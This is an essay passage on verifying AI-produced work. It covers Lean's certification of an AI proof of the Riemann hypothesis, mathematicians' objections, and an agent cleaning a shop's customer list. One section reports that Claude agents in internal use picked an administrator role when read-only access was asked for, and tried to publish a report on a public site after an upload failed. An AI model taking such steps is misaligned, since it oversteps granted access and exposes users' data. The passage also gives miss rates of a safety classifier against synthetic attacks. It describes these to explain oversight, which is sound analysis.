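Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one. This is why the statement excludes 1.

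The definitions matter because a checker takes them as given. Suppose a file defined the "zeta function" as the constant 1. Lean would accept a very short proof that all its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, because the function has no zeros. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that users can give a famous name to a different statement or override the standard definitions of numbers. To rule this out for Alpöge's proof, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that the statement matched the theorem he had proved.

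That still leaves Mathlib's definition of the zeta function to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes its development. Specialists in Lean and number theory have reviewed the formal statement. Most readers couldn't do this themselves, so they rely on knowing who did, which means the certificate also depends on transactive memory. Deriving consequences from the theorem helps too, because a theorem about the wrong function probably wouldn't have the right consequences. People have already derived some facts about the primes from it, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

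A program can also pass every automatic check and still rely on unjustified assumptions. Lean lets users skip a step or add an axiom, even a false one, so the guide tells readers to list the axioms a proof uses and accept only three standard ones. Alpöge's proof uses only those. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that its code compiled but relied on three additional axioms. Somebody still has to compare these axioms with the published theorems they stand for, as Root.cz notes.

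One program can check another's work without much circularity, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, decides whether a step is valid. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

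### What the medallists object to

A correct answer may still not be what people wanted from the work. Ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

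The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. AI can now produce the solution by itself, and they fear that a mass of true-or-false answers will crowd out new ideas. They add that ideas conceived by AI never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them.

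In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already accept some arguments that no individual can fully absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages written over decades. Nguyen expects that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians working together, and doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw.

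Nguyen's example shows that mathematics can continue with proofs that no one person fully understands, but the people who produced the classification each understood their own part. After the Lean certification, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. How much this matters depends on the reader. Large parts of number theory assume the generalized form of the hypothesis, and a mathematician who uses those results needs to know only that it is true. Someone who wants to know why the primes behave as the hypothesis describes learns very little from the certificate.

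Mathematicians have started to understand the proof, however. Root.cz describes a 15-step account of the basic argument by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, and two expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on the two expositions, and nobody has fully reviewed them. An earlier AI proof suggests how much such arguments can be simplified. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante.

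So people can check a result first and understand it later, which partly answers the medallists, though less well for less famous problems. OpenAI released 377 results at once that October, and most will presumably get far less attention. People who prove a theorem themselves also learn which approaches fail and why. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, and anyone who has only the checked file has to reconstruct it. The rejected alternatives in the shop's decision log preserve the same kind of knowledge on a small scale.

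### Work that a check can't settle

In August 2026, Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over eleven days. Anthropic reports that the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a rival effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the proof's 13 million lines and ran the standard checking tool himself.

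"Clean up the list so that each customer gets one statement" is also one line, but it doesn't define "customer". A program that checks the result needs a definition, and if the agent provides it, the program will approve the agent's interpretation even if the user meant something else. Exact checking works outside mathematics when people have written down exact rules. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions its use for chip designs and for software that calculates French family benefits. Few instructions to an agent are that precise, and making them so can take longer than doing the task.

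Checking the result can also miss side effects. A proof establishes its theorem whatever else happens on the computer, but a user also cares about the rest of the business. The count would still be 788 if the agent had also overwritten phone numbers or emailed every customer. Comparing the list with last night's copy would reveal the overwritten phone numbers but not the emails. To look in the right places, the user needs some idea of what the agent could access, including the manager login.

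Some decisions depend on what the user values, such as whether to keep the seven merges based on postal addresses. Keeping those pairs apart would mean mailing at most seven extra statements, while each wrong merge could send one person's bill to another. A program can report those consequences, but the user has to decide whether protecting customers' privacy is worth the extra postage.

### A second model as reviewer

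Users can also have another AI model do the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human testers.

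Two of the actions it stopped inside Anthropic show side effects that an ordinary test could miss. In one, a user had asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role that would have worked but gave full administrative control. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

The classifier needs to understand the situation, as a person does. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, the classifier missed 12%. After Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so these rates don't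 apply to everyday use.

A reviewer that reads the same text as the agent may miss the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and 30 of them depend on facts missing from the text, such as the meaning of the "region" column. If a reviewer catches 80% of the other 70, it misses 44 in all. A second, equally good reviewer whose errors are independent would reduce this to about 33, and a third to about 31, but adding reviewers would not catch the 30 that depend on missing facts. Reviewers built on similar models probably also miss many of the same things, so real gains would be smaller. Lean's checkers don't have this problem, because the exported file contains everything they need to decide whether a step is valid.

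Giving the reviewer different information helps more than adding reviewers. The reviewer should see the user's own words, the agent's raw record and an untouched copy of the original list, because the agent's write-up can persuade a reviewer too, as Greenblatt found. Even then, a reviewer built to stop dangerous actions would have little reason to block merging two lodgers' entries, because that is a routine, reversible change to the user's own data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

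### What the two models must share

A user can check an agent's result even if the two of them understand the method very differently, but they still have to agree on the check's assumptions.

| What both must agree on | Riemann proof | Customer list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal and its terms | Mathlib's statement and its definition of the zeta function | What counts as a customer |
| What the agent may assume | Three standard axioms | Whether a shared postal address means one customer |
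| What must not change | Mathlib's definitions | Phone numbers, other files, and anything customers receive |
| What the check covers | Every step of the argument | The number of records, but not whether each merge was right |
| Which choices the user keeps | None that affect whether the theorem is true | Whether to risk a wrong merge to save a statement |

Specialists had settled nearly all of this for the Riemann proof before Alpöge started, and anyone can look it up. The shop's user and agent have to settle it themselves, and the user may not learn that they disagree about the second row until the agent asks.

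A user who has to change the work later needs to know more than whether the results are correct. Someone who rewrites the shop's matching rules next year will need the reasons for the old ones. If nobody has kept up with those reasons, the shop will have cognitive debt even if the list passed every check.
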